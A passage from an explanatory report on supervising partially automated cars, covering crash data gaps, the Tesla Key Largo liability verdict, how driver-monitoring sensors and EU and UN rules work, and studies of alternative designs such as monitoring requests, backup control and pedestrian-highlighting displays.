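That gap does not show that Teslas crash more often, because most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmit automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. The NTSB concluded that crashes under partial automation are probably underreported. Tesla's figures may also be incomplete, since the company told NHTSA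 that data limitations kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

Even when a crash is reported, the records may contain little information about the driver. US rules do not require cars to record how partial automation was operating, and few of the public records show where the driver was looking. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data from both BlueCruise crashes, and without it they could not have established that BlueCruise was on. One module in the San Antonio car had failed to record the crash.

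The definition of a pedestrian crash varies. Transport Topics described Story's death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation, but Benavides Leon had died while on foot four years earlier. A count limited to people the automated car hit directly would exclude her.

Comparing large groups of cars avoids some of these problems. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study comparing Nissan and BMW models with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. Partial automation did not lower crash rates. But the study covered crashes in general and older cars (model years 2013 to 2019), so it cannot show how often supervising drivers miss pedestrians.

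### Who is responsible?

Manufacturers argue that a driver using partial automation remains responsible for the car. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking away and overriding the car's safety features. It argued that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that it had given clear warnings, and that McGee had not read them. It also said that making manufacturers pay when reckless drivers misuse safety technology would discourage companies from developing it and lead to more deaths. Ford made a narrower defence after the NTSB's report, noting that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA.

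In August 2025, a Miami jury accepted only part of Tesla's argument and found the company 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

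The victims' side had argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads like Card Sound Road, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for the Tahoe. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla had also recorded him repeatedly misusing Autopilot but had not significantly restricted his access to it.

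Tesla's strongest argument is about causation, because nobody can show that McGee would have ignored his phone in an ordinary car. Its warning about discouraging safety technology is less convincing. Good evidence supports automatic emergency braking, but the IIHS found no added safety benefit from partial automation in the Nissans and BMWs it studied. The jury's division of blame reflects that a driver can be responsible for looking away and the manufacturer for making that easier.

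The public tends to put most of the blame on the driver. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes an online experiment that Niek Beckers and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. Each of 250 people read one of five stories about a crash in which partial automation failed unexpectedly. The driver was paying attention in one story and distracted in different ways in the other four. Participants then rated how much they blamed the driver, the car and the manufacturer, each on a 100-point scale.

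Participants blamed distracted drivers more than the attentive one, although they thought distracted drivers were less able to take control. It made no difference whether the driver had chosen to look at a news display or had drifted into thinking about dinner. Many reasoned that the driver should have known the automation could fail.

Beckers and colleagues use the term "culpability gap" for the difference between the blame drivers receive and the blame they deserve. They argue that responsibility should match a person's ability to control the car, and that some of it should shift to the manufacturer when automation reduces that ability. The experiment measured only how people assign blame, so it cannot show how much blame drivers deserve.

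The argument is also more persuasive for a driver whose mind wanders on a long, uneventful journey than for McGee, who reached for his phone, or the Philadelphia driver, who had been drinking. They too were less able to take control, but largely because of their own choices.

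## Can a car tell whether its driver is paying attention?

Driver monitoring systems estimate whether a driver is attentive from where the hands are, or where the head and eyes point, because they cannot measure attention directly. If the software classifies the driver as inattentive, the car gives an attention reminder. In the Philadelphia crash, a camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen when she was probably looking at a phone.

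### Hands on the wheel

The simplest systems use a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel adds small forces that the car's steering motor does not produce, and the software treats these as evidence of a driver. If it detects none for a set time, it gives a reminder.

A driver who holds the wheel lightly may not produce enough force for a steering sensor to register. In a month-long study of 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, IIHS researchers counted 3,858 attention warnings, and about half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Some cars instead use a touch sensor, which detects the change in a weak electric field when a hand touches the rim, so the driver does not have to push the wheel. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

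Sumwalt (2019), as chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that force on the steering wheel is a misleading measure of a driver's engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a hand on the wheel reveals little about where the driver is looking. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car had detected force on the wheel for only 2% of the time Autopilot was on before the crash. By that measure, the driver seemed very disengaged. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing attention. Five replied with the steps they were taking, and Tesla did not officially respond.

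### How a camera reaches a verdict

A driver-facing camera usually films in infrared, which works at night and through many sunglasses. Software finds the face in each image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. It compares the positions of these points with their layout on a typical head to calculate how far the driver's head has turned. A system that also tracks the eyes locates the pupils and combines the angles of the eyes and head into a line of gaze. It then works out which part of the car or road this line meets. If the driver doesn't need to look there, the system starts a timer and classifies the driver as inattentive when the timer reaches its limit.

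A system that tracks only the driver's head can miss a glance down at a phone, because people can look down without moving their heads. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, calls this a "lizard" movement and a turn of the head an "owl" movement. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points for detecting each. Very dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel can stop a camera from monitoring the driver. In those cases, Euro NCAP asks only that the car alert the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working.

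Whether a car classes its driver as distracted also depends on which directions count as looking away. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the technical rules for the distraction warning that new cars in the EU must have. They require a warning only when the driver looks into one zone, roughly everything more than 30 degrees below eye level except the windscreen, the windows and a ten-degree margin around them. The zone includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and often the centre screen.

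The rules define these zones by their angle from the driver's eyes, so a phone held up in front of the windscreen counts as part of the windscreen unless the manufacturer chooses a stricter definition. A car could meet the EU rules and still not warn someone holding a phone as the Philadelphia driver apparently did. Euro NCAP's test is harder and awards points for detecting a phone held in several places, including in front of the windscreen. But it leaves out the central part of the driver's view, where a phone is hardest to tell apart from the road.

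### How long a driver can look away

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving cars with partial automation in the EU and in other countries that apply UN vehicle rules. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the negotiations.) At speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away must receive a series of increasingly urgent responses:

1. Within 5 seconds, a visual reminder to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration.
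2. Within another 3 seconds, a more intense version of the reminder.
3. Within another 5 seconds, an instruction to take over the steering.
4. Within 10 seconds of the first intensified warning, the start of an automatic safe stop.

A car that used all the time allowed would begin its stop 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 50 km/h, it would travel 250 metres in that time. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one of these stops, the car must keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

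The limits for a single glance differ between the main European rules and tests.

| Rule or test | Longest glance before a warning | Distance travelled |
|---|---:|---:|
| UN Regulation 171, partial automation on | 5 seconds | 69 m at 50 km/h |
| EU distraction warning, 50 km/h and above | 3.5 seconds | 49 m at 50 km/h |
| EU distraction warning, 20 to 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 50 m at 30 km/h |
| Euro NCAP, 20 km/h and above | 3 to 4 seconds | 42 to 56 m at 50 km/h |

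The man on the shopping street stepped out 40 metres ahead of the car, less than three seconds away. Under any of these limits, a driver could look down just before he appeared and hit him before the first warning. Warnings will rarely save a particular pedestrian, then, but they can still help if they lead drivers to take fewer long glances away from the road.

The EU distraction warning may switch off while partial automation with its own suitable monitoring is on. At 50 km/h or more, the longest permitted glance at the driver's lap can therefore rise from 3.5 to 5 seconds when the car begins to steer itself. Drivers also tend to look away more at that point. The UN regulation covers more directions, though, because it counts any gaze away from areas relevant to driving.

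Under the UN regulation, a driver can count as visually engaged again after looking back for as little as 200 milliseconds. Each of the San Antonio driver's last brief looks at the road would meet that minimum. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances but leaves the details to them. Euro NCAP usually defines such a pattern as ten seconds of looking away within any 30. At the rate he looked away in the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver would have reached that total in about 12 seconds.

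### What the sensors cannot detect

The table shows what each kind of monitoring could reveal about the three drivers on the shopping street. The last column applies to a car that compares the driver's gaze with the positions of pedestrians it has detected.

| What the driver does | Wheel sensor | Camera | Camera matched to detected pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a message | Nothing, if her hands are on the wheel | She is looking away | She has not looked at the man, if the car has detected him |
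| Looks at the man without noticing him | Nothing | She seems attentive | She seems to have seen him |
| Sees him and waits for the car to brake | Nothing | She seems attentive | She seems to have seen him |

UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, criticises the same limitation in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), arguing that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

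A driver's gaze over a longer period may give some indication of whether they are paying attention. One measure, described in a study for the European Commission, is the percentage of a minute that the driver spends looking within eight degrees of the centre of the road. A low percentage means the driver is often looking elsewhere, and a very high one may mean the driver is staring ahead but thinking about something else. Drivers who missed the pink bear looked around less than those who remembered it, and a gaze concentrated on the centre of the road was one of the warning signs in the Volvo experiments. The EU rules let manufacturers add warnings for cognitive distraction but do not require them.

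False alarms make such warnings difficult to use. Suppose a driver's mind is elsewhere 5% of the time, and a system correctly flags 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 5% of the minutes in which the driver is attentive. About half of all warnings will be false. A driver on an empty, straight road also has good reason to look straight ahead. Drivers who receive many unnecessary warnings are likely to start ignoring them or turn the system off.

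### Did the driver look at this pedestrian?

Some researchers have tried to check whether the driver looked at particular road users. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tested this in Sydney with seven people who took turns acting as the safety driver in a self-driving car, completing 25 laps of an urban route between them. An infrared camera tracked the direction of the driver's head, while cameras and a laser scanner on the car located pedestrians and other vehicles.

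The software compared the angle of the driver's head with the angle of each detected object. An object counted fully if it fell within a central region of ten degrees, and half as much in a five-degree region beyond that. The researchers focused on a busy T-junction and calculated the share of detected objects each driver had faced there. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, then sorted the laps into 15 with "regular" attention and 10 with "low" attention. In one regular lap, the driver faced 75% of the pedestrian detections, compared with 58% in one low-attention lap.

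All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, and five had at least one low-attention lap later. Gerling Konrad and colleagues link this to automation complacency. But the algorithm had to split the laps into two groups, so some laps would have ended up in the low-attention group however attentive the drivers were. Nobody tested what the drivers had noticed, and they may simply have turned their heads less because they had come to know the junction.

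The method was also too coarse, and its range too short, to protect a pedestrian at normal city speeds. It considered objects only up to 15 metres ahead, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about 1.1 seconds. A region ten degrees wide spans 2.6 metres at that distance and 7 metres at 40 metres, enough to include both a pedestrian and the van beside him. Tracking the eyes as well as the head would make the estimate more precise.

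Even in the regular lap, the driver was not facing the pedestrian in a quarter of the detections. A car that warned the driver each time would do so constantly on a busy street, mostly about people staying on the pavement. Gerling Konrad and colleagues plan to add maps so that the software can distinguish those people from pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross.

This kind of check might have helped in Tempe, where the Uber car detected Elaine Herzberg several seconds before the operator looked up. Even without recognising her as a pedestrian, the software could have registered that the operator had not looked towards an object near the car's path. The check cannot work if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because it then has nothing to compare with the driver's gaze.

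Even precise eye tracking can't confirm that a driver has noticed a pedestrian, because people can look at something without noticing it. In the phone experiment, students looked at billboards that they later failed to recognise. A gaze-matching system would have recorded all of those billboards as seen.

Some cars on sale already use a simpler form of the idea. The BMW iX3 uses eye tracking to confirm lane changes, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The car only has to detect that the driver has looked in the right direction, which is much easier than determining whether they have noticed a cyclist there.

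### Do reminders make drivers more attentive?

The IIHS study of 14 Autopilot users suggests that reminders change what drivers do without necessarily making them watch the road. The participants drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a little over 12,000 miles (19,000 kilometres) with Autopilot on, and received a warning about once every three miles. The car then relied only on a torque sensor to monitor drivers. They usually responded within about three seconds, most often by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and in 16 of those cases the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

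Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. Around the time of the reminders, drivers looked away more, did more side tasks and more often had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after each reminder ended. They had apparently learned to respond in time to prevent an escalation, and some used this to continue whatever was distracting them.

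Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure that drivers also pay attention. Her study was small and covered one system. A camera-based system would at least make drivers look up instead of nudging the wheel, although they might learn to time their glances just as they time their nudges.

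IIHS found a similar problem in its study of 29 people who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. During the study, Volvo updated the car's steering software and later its attention reminders. When the automation was on, the group that drove after both updates still spent more than 30% of their time doing things like eating or using electronics. This does not prove the new reminders failed, because the researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways.

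Gaze-based reminders seem better at getting drivers to look at the road. In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers who received them looked ahead more than those who did not, but more than a quarter still hit the object.

Some drivers also deliberately defeat the checks. Lockouts are meant to deter persistent misuse, but a lockout that lasts only one drive may not deter someone like George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, who kept using Autopilot despite repeated strikeouts.

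### Rules and ratings in late 2026

The original version of UN Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A first series of amendments allows cars to operate without the hands-on reminder under certain conditions (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

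Countries adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Amendments become binding only after a six-month period for objections, so these are unlikely to take effect before the end of the year. ETSC says they allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for this on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including on city streets. Allowing these manoeuvres on city streets matters more for pedestrians, because it gives drivers there more to supervise.

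Some governments had doubts about these changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China, which was still developing its own national standard, asked in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the second series, but warned that hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to full automation.

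Another draft, from April 2026, would have allowed hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Norway's representative asked what safety benefit this would bring. The working party amended the draft in May and sent it for a vote in November.

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has needed a distraction warning and emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Drivers can turn the distraction warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a new UN regulation adopted in March 2026 is based on the same EU rules, so other countries can now apply them too.

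Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but they give manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades partial automation separately, using the lower of two scores, one for how much the car assists and one for how well it keeps the driver engaged. Driver monitoring provides only a quarter of the engagement score. The rest comes from things like clear status displays, a name that does not imply self-driving, and steering that lets the driver make corrections easily.

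Euro NCAP also lets some cars suppress distraction warnings, including those for phone use, for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. To qualify, a car must respond to distraction by making its emergency systems more sensitive as well as by warning the driver. Fewer warnings could make monitoring less annoying, and drivers less likely to turn it off, but a driver who returns to their phone might not be warned again.

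The United States relies on voluntary guidelines, recalls and ratings. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla's software update made the alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

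IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in 2024. To earn the best ratings, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its reminders quickly and lock out drivers who do not respond. According to Motor1's *IIHS*, IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems it tested poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable.

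## What could the driver be given to do besides watch?

A driver monitoring system can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it leaves the driver with the same dull job. Designers can also change the job, though each change may help drivers notice some pedestrians and make them miss others.

| Design | What the driver does | New failure it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring requests | Watches when the car asks | Waits for a further instruction before braking |
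| Added tasks | Answers questions or talks now and then | Is busy with the task when a pedestrian appears |
| Shared or backup control | Steers and brakes, with help from the car | Cannot get control back in time |
| Pedestrian highlighting | Watches a road with markers on detected people | Overlooks people without markers |
| Emergency braking | Drives or supervises as before | Relies on brakes that have limits |
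| Narrower operating conditions | Drives manually where pedestrians are common | Misses pedestrians as any manual driver might |
| Full automation | Nothing | Cannot correct the car's mistakes |

### Asking for attention at crossings

A monitoring request is an alert to watch the road because the car is approaching a place where the driver may have to take over. The driver keeps watching but does not have to take control unless a takeover request follows. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested monitoring requests with 41 people in a driving simulator in Munich. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so drivers could look away between requests and play Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet.

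Each person drove two sessions of about 14 minutes, in an order that varied between people. Each session had five zebra crossings on city streets, and at two of them pedestrians walked out from behind a bus stop or a truck. In one session, drivers heard a gong and the words "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each crossing, when the car was 167 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. Seven seconds later, if pedestrians were crossing, the car issued a takeover request. In the other session, drivers got only the takeover request, five seconds before the car would have hit someone.

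The monitoring requests worked well. When the takeover request came, drivers were already looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without a monitoring request. On average, they had a hand on the wheel 0.4 seconds before the takeover request, instead of 2.6 seconds after it. They braked 1.86 seconds after the request instead of 2.30. The car travels about six metres in those 0.44 seconds, and Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for that much longer would take another 13 km/h off its speed.

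Needless requests caused few problems in this experiment. Drivers braked at only one of the 114 crossings where a monitoring request came but nobody crossed. They rated the session with monitoring requests as less demanding than the session without them (21 out of 100 compared with 27), and 31 of the 38 people in the analysis preferred it.

Real streets would produce many more needless requests. Two in five monitoring requests in the experiment led to a takeover, but a driver might pass hundreds of crossings on real streets before the car failed at one. If a street has a crossing every 500 metres, a car at 50 km/h spends a third of its time within 12 seconds of reaching one. Drivers who get so many needless requests may stop looking up, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A 2017 study by Tijerina and colleagues found this effect when a car often announced that it was uncertain but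 drivers did not need to respond.

A final session tested what happens when the car misses the pedestrians. Drivers received the monitoring request as usual, but no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but still hit the pedestrians, and all three said they had been relying on the takeover request. The other drivers also braked late, 2.37 seconds after the first pedestrian came into view, compared with 1.82 seconds at the second crossing where they had received both requests.

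These drivers erred much as the Volvo drivers did, but they were waiting for an instruction rather than for the car to brake. The researchers had told them that a takeover request would come only if the car detected the event. With three crashes among 38 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The whole group's slower braking is stronger evidence that drivers had learned to respond to the request instead of the pedestrian. Another driver had hit a pedestrian earlier, in the session without monitoring requests, after deliberately not braking to see whether the car would.

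The car needs only a map and its own position to issue a monitoring request, so it can issue one even when its sensors miss the person at the crossing. But it cannot use a map to predict that a man will step out between parked vans, or that someone will cross far from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did. The method also suits Level 3 better than Level 2. Between crossings, the drivers in Munich looked at the road less than a fifth of the time. A supervising driver at Level 2 would be in serious danger if they took a request to watch at crossings as permission to look away elsewhere.

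### When does an extra task help?

Drivers already find other things to do. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers busy with other tasks, cites a review that attributes this habit partly to monotony and boredom. A car could offer a safer activity than a phone, but whether any added task helps depends on whether supervising drivers have too little mental work or too much.

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car and respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. One group also answered occasional general-knowledge questions. Another answered questions about driving and the road, and had to scan the scene to find the answers. A third group had no questions.

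Participants detected hazards less accurately and more slowly as the drive went on, but those who answered general-knowledge questions declined less than either of the other groups. Neither account of the vigilance decrement fully predicts this. The underload account predicts that both kinds of question would help, especially questions about the road because they were more engaging, while the overload account predicts that both would do harm. Mishler and Chen conclude that exhaustion and disengagement both contribute to the decline. General-knowledge questions may give people a break from watching, whereas questions about the road place more demands on the visual attention they need to spot hazards.

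In earlier research, the added tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional, and did not compete with the main task. In a 1985 experiment by Drory, a short voice task every 15 minutes improved truck drivers' performance on a long simulated drive. In another experiment, air traffic controllers' vigilance no longer declined when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. Continuous tasks that require people to hold information in mind while watching tend to worsen the decline in vigilance. That may be why an occasional quiz can help while a long phone conversation makes drivers fail to notice things they look at.

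Even a useful task can make drivers miss more hazards while they are doing it. Suppose drivers miss 10% of hazards over a long drive, and occasional questions reduce this to 8% between questions but raise it to 20% while the driver is answering. If answering takes up 5% of the drive, drivers miss 8.6% of hazards overall. If it takes up 20%, they miss 10.4%, which is more than they would miss with no questions. A car should ask its questions on quiet stretches of road, and never on the approach to a crossing.

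A recent trial used conversation instead of a quiz. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (*Small Talk, Big Impact?*, 2025) put 40 people in a prototype Level 3 car for 50 minutes on a closed track in Australia. Near the end, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with "Zoe", a voice assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4. It asked how alert they felt, what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 did not talk to it.

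Cockram and colleagues conclude that the assistant helped fatigued drivers stay vigilant, based on sleepiness ratings, video and interviews. None of these shows whether a driver would notice a pedestrian. Zoe's questions about the surroundings also resemble the road questions that did not help the students. A conversation may wake a drowsy driver without making an alert one any better at spotting hazards. Mahajan and colleagues found some evidence of a practical benefit. Their voice agent played recorded messages every three minutes, and drivers who had it were 39% more likely to take over successfully. But that was also Level 3 driving, where the car tells the driver when to take over, and a supervising driver may get no such prompt.

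In *When Context Dominates* (2026), the type of hazard affected how drivers took over much more than doing another task beforehand did. The task may have relieved the boredom of supervising, with its benefits and drawbacks cancelling out. Or drivers may have neglected the task and kept watching the road. Either way, the result is not evidence that the task clearly helped.

A very simple task may become useless with practice. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites research showing that drivers can learn to do this automatically while their awareness of the situation declines. Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel after each reminder seem to have learned a similar habit. An added task therefore needs to vary enough to require thought, but not be so hard that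 the driver keeps thinking about it when a hazard appears.

### Keeping the driver in control

The driver could also keep driving while the car helps. With shared steering, the driver and a motor both apply force to the wheel, so the driver still has to watch the road. The motor can work continuously, or only when the car starts to stray. In 2015, Petermeijer and colleagues found that occasional support avoided some of the complacency that continuous support produced. But this evidence is about lane keeping, and does not show that shared steering helps anyone notice pedestrians.

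Backup control reverses the usual arrangement, so that the human drives and the automation takes over when the human stops paying attention. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of it with 91 students in a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology. Every student also had a distracting memory task on a laptop beside the screen. The drive lasted less than three minutes at about 70 km/h. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation could not avoid either.

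Some students supervised an automated car with their hands off the wheel or one hand on it. Others drove with one of four kinds of backup, and a final group drove without automation. The table covers the 89 students in the analysis.

| Who drove | Students | Hazards with no attempt to respond | Time classed as visually distracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car, driver's hands off | 13 | 12 of 26 | 76% |
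| Car, driver's hand on the wheel | 13 | 4 of 26 | 74% |
| Driver, with automated backup | 51 | 3 of 102 | 54% |
| Driver alone | 12 | 0 of 24 | 53% |

Supervising drivers failed to respond to 31% of hazards, compared with 3% for drivers with backup. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers checked steering and braking records for the supervising drivers but relied on an experimenter's judgement of whether the others had noticed the hazard or tried to avoid it.

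A more serious problem is that drivers with backup still hit 45 of the 102 hazards, while those driving without automation hit none. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to peculiarities of the simulation. In 18 of these, the backup system malfunctioned, and in the other 19, the driver tried to avoid the hazard but could not regain control from the automation.

Those 19 collisions show a danger that could also exist in a real backup system. A distracted driver normally had to look at the road for four seconds to get control back. The researchers had intended two seconds, but a software error doubled the time. The motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead, so a driver who looked up at that moment could see it and turn the wheel, but the automation would keep driving towards it. A safer system would return control as soon as the driver steered or braked firmly, although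 the driver would sometimes not yet understand the situation.

One version of the backup took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. A second version also required signs that the car was about to leave the road or hit something. The second version controlled the car for 17% of the drive, compared with 56% for the first, and drivers preferred it when the display showed whether the automation was active. But drivers hit 33 of 50 hazards with the second version and 12 of 52 with the first. The first version slowed the car so often that some drivers may never have reached the motorcycle, so these figures don't reliably show which version is safer.

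The researchers also hid the automation's status from half of the drivers with backup, reasoning that people can hardly rely on help they don't know about. Hiding it caused no measurable harm, but it didn't reduce distraction either. Three minutes is too short for drivers to come to rely much on a backup system, and owners would probably notice if a system took over their steering.

A hand on the wheel seemed to help much more in Delft than in the Volvo experiments. Ten of the 13 hands-off drivers did not respond to the tree, compared with two of the 13 with a hand on the wheel (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005). Two drivers in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for driving. Some hands-off drivers may also have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene, though the first collision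 would have removed that doubt. A hand on the wheel may help less once drivers have learned to trust the car, as many of the Volvo drivers had.

### Pointing out pedestrians

An augmented-reality head-up display projects images onto the windscreen so that they appear attached to objects outside. A car could use one to mark each pedestrian it has detected. The markers would draw the driver's attention to people who might cross, and the absence of a marker on someone would be a warning that the car might not brake for them.

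In *Intelligent Mobility in the City*, Lanzer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would take that warning. They analysed responses from 65 drivers in an online experiment, who watched short simulated videos showing the view from the driver's seat of an automated car. Circles appeared above pedestrians' heads and turned dark blue if the car predicted that the person would cross. In half of the main videos, the person who crossed had no circle.

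The missing circle raised viewers' average willingness to take over from 26 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100 and slightly lowered their trust in the car. Viewers had therefore noticed the problem and understood what it might mean, but many still preferred to leave the car in control. They had some reason to, because the researchers had told them that the car had emergency braking and needed no intervention. The experiment measured what people said they would do after a 20-second video. A supervising driver who has seen thousands of correct circles might be much slower to notice a missing one.

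Highlighting also draws the driver's attention to pedestrians the car has already detected, who need the driver's help least. Suppose a driver notices 90% of pedestrians without markers. With markers, the driver notices 98% of marked pedestrians but only 80% of unmarked ones. If the car brakes for everyone it marks, noticing more of the marked pedestrians saves nobody, and the driver now misses twice as many of the pedestrians the car has missed. Markers would be more useful when a car detects a pedestrian but does not respond. This happened in Key Largo, although the driver there was not looking at the windscreen.

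A display could also make drivers slower to act by increasing their trust in the car, which designers often treat as a benefit. In a 2020 virtual-reality study by Colley and colleagues, people trusted an automated car more when it displayed pedestrians' intentions, although the car drove the same way without the display. All 21 Volvo drivers who hit the object had reported high trust in the car.

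A head-up display can hide things from the driver. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, 2025) had 24 people drive a real car on a closed road in Virginia while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They drove manually at 56 km/h, 150 metres behind another car. They also had to call out when they saw the other car's centre brake light come on, a child-sized mannequin by the road or a small wooden target.

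Drivers completely missed 42 of the 576 objects. By implication, they missed four of 144 when they had nothing to read and 15 of 144 with three-line messages. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they had looked towards the object in 33 of the 38 misses with usable recordings. The object was a brake light in 29 of those 33 misses and a wooden target in the other four. No driver completely missed the child.

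de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard classify the 33 cases as inattentional blindness, but this is doubtful for two reasons. Drivers knew which objects to look for and had practised, so the objects were not unexpected. The text also appeared in front of the brake light, and the eye tracker recorded where drivers were looking by direction. A driver who was reading a word might therefore have counted as looking at the light behind it. Still, the practical result is worrying, because a display that keeps drivers' eyes pointing forwards can make them miss something in the same direction.

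Drivers noticed the mannequin every time, which is encouraging, but they may have done so because of its size and not because it looked like a child. It was 1.2 metres tall, while the target was only 18 centimetres across. The display also showed messages unrelated to the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two other studies in which boxes drawn around hazards, such as pedestrians, made drivers less likely to miss them. A display for supervising drivers should therefore show nothing unrelated to driving, and researchers should test it with pedestrians it fails to mark.

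### Not relying on the driver

Automatic emergency braking does not need the driver to notice anything, and it protects pedestrians whether a person or the automation is driving. Lanzer and colleagues cite a 2019 modelling study in which Haus and colleagues estimated that fitting it to every vehicle would reduce pedestrians' risk of death by up to 87%. Emergency braking works less well or not at all at high speeds, and if it shares a camera with the rest of the automation, glare can disable both. A separate sensor, such as radar, would make that less likely.

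The EU already requires pedestrian emergency braking on new cars. In the United States, NHTSA issued a similar rule in April 2024, requiring new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians, in daylight and darkness, by September 2029. In January 2025, a carmakers' trade association asked a federal court to overturn the rule.

A manufacturer can also restrict where partial automation works. If the system switches off before the car enters a shopping street, nobody has to supervise it there. The driver would then drive manually in the city, with emergency braking as a backup. Manual drivers miss pedestrians too, and no experiment has compared how often they and supervising drivers do so on the same busy streets. The students in Delft who drove without automation avoided both hazards despite the memory task, which is some evidence for the restriction.

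Full automation removes the driver's job. Lanzer and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Utriainen, which estimated that automated driving could have prevented up to 73% of the pedestrian crashes it examined. Even on that estimate, more than a quarter of the crashes would still happen, with no driver to prevent them.

Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, sorts possible remedies into six groups: avoiding human supervision, limiting how long or where people supervise, changing how they experience it or sharing the responsibility, training or selecting supervisors, designing for how they think, and using the surroundings. Most of the designs here fit one of these groups, but the list also includes shorter spells of supervision and better training.

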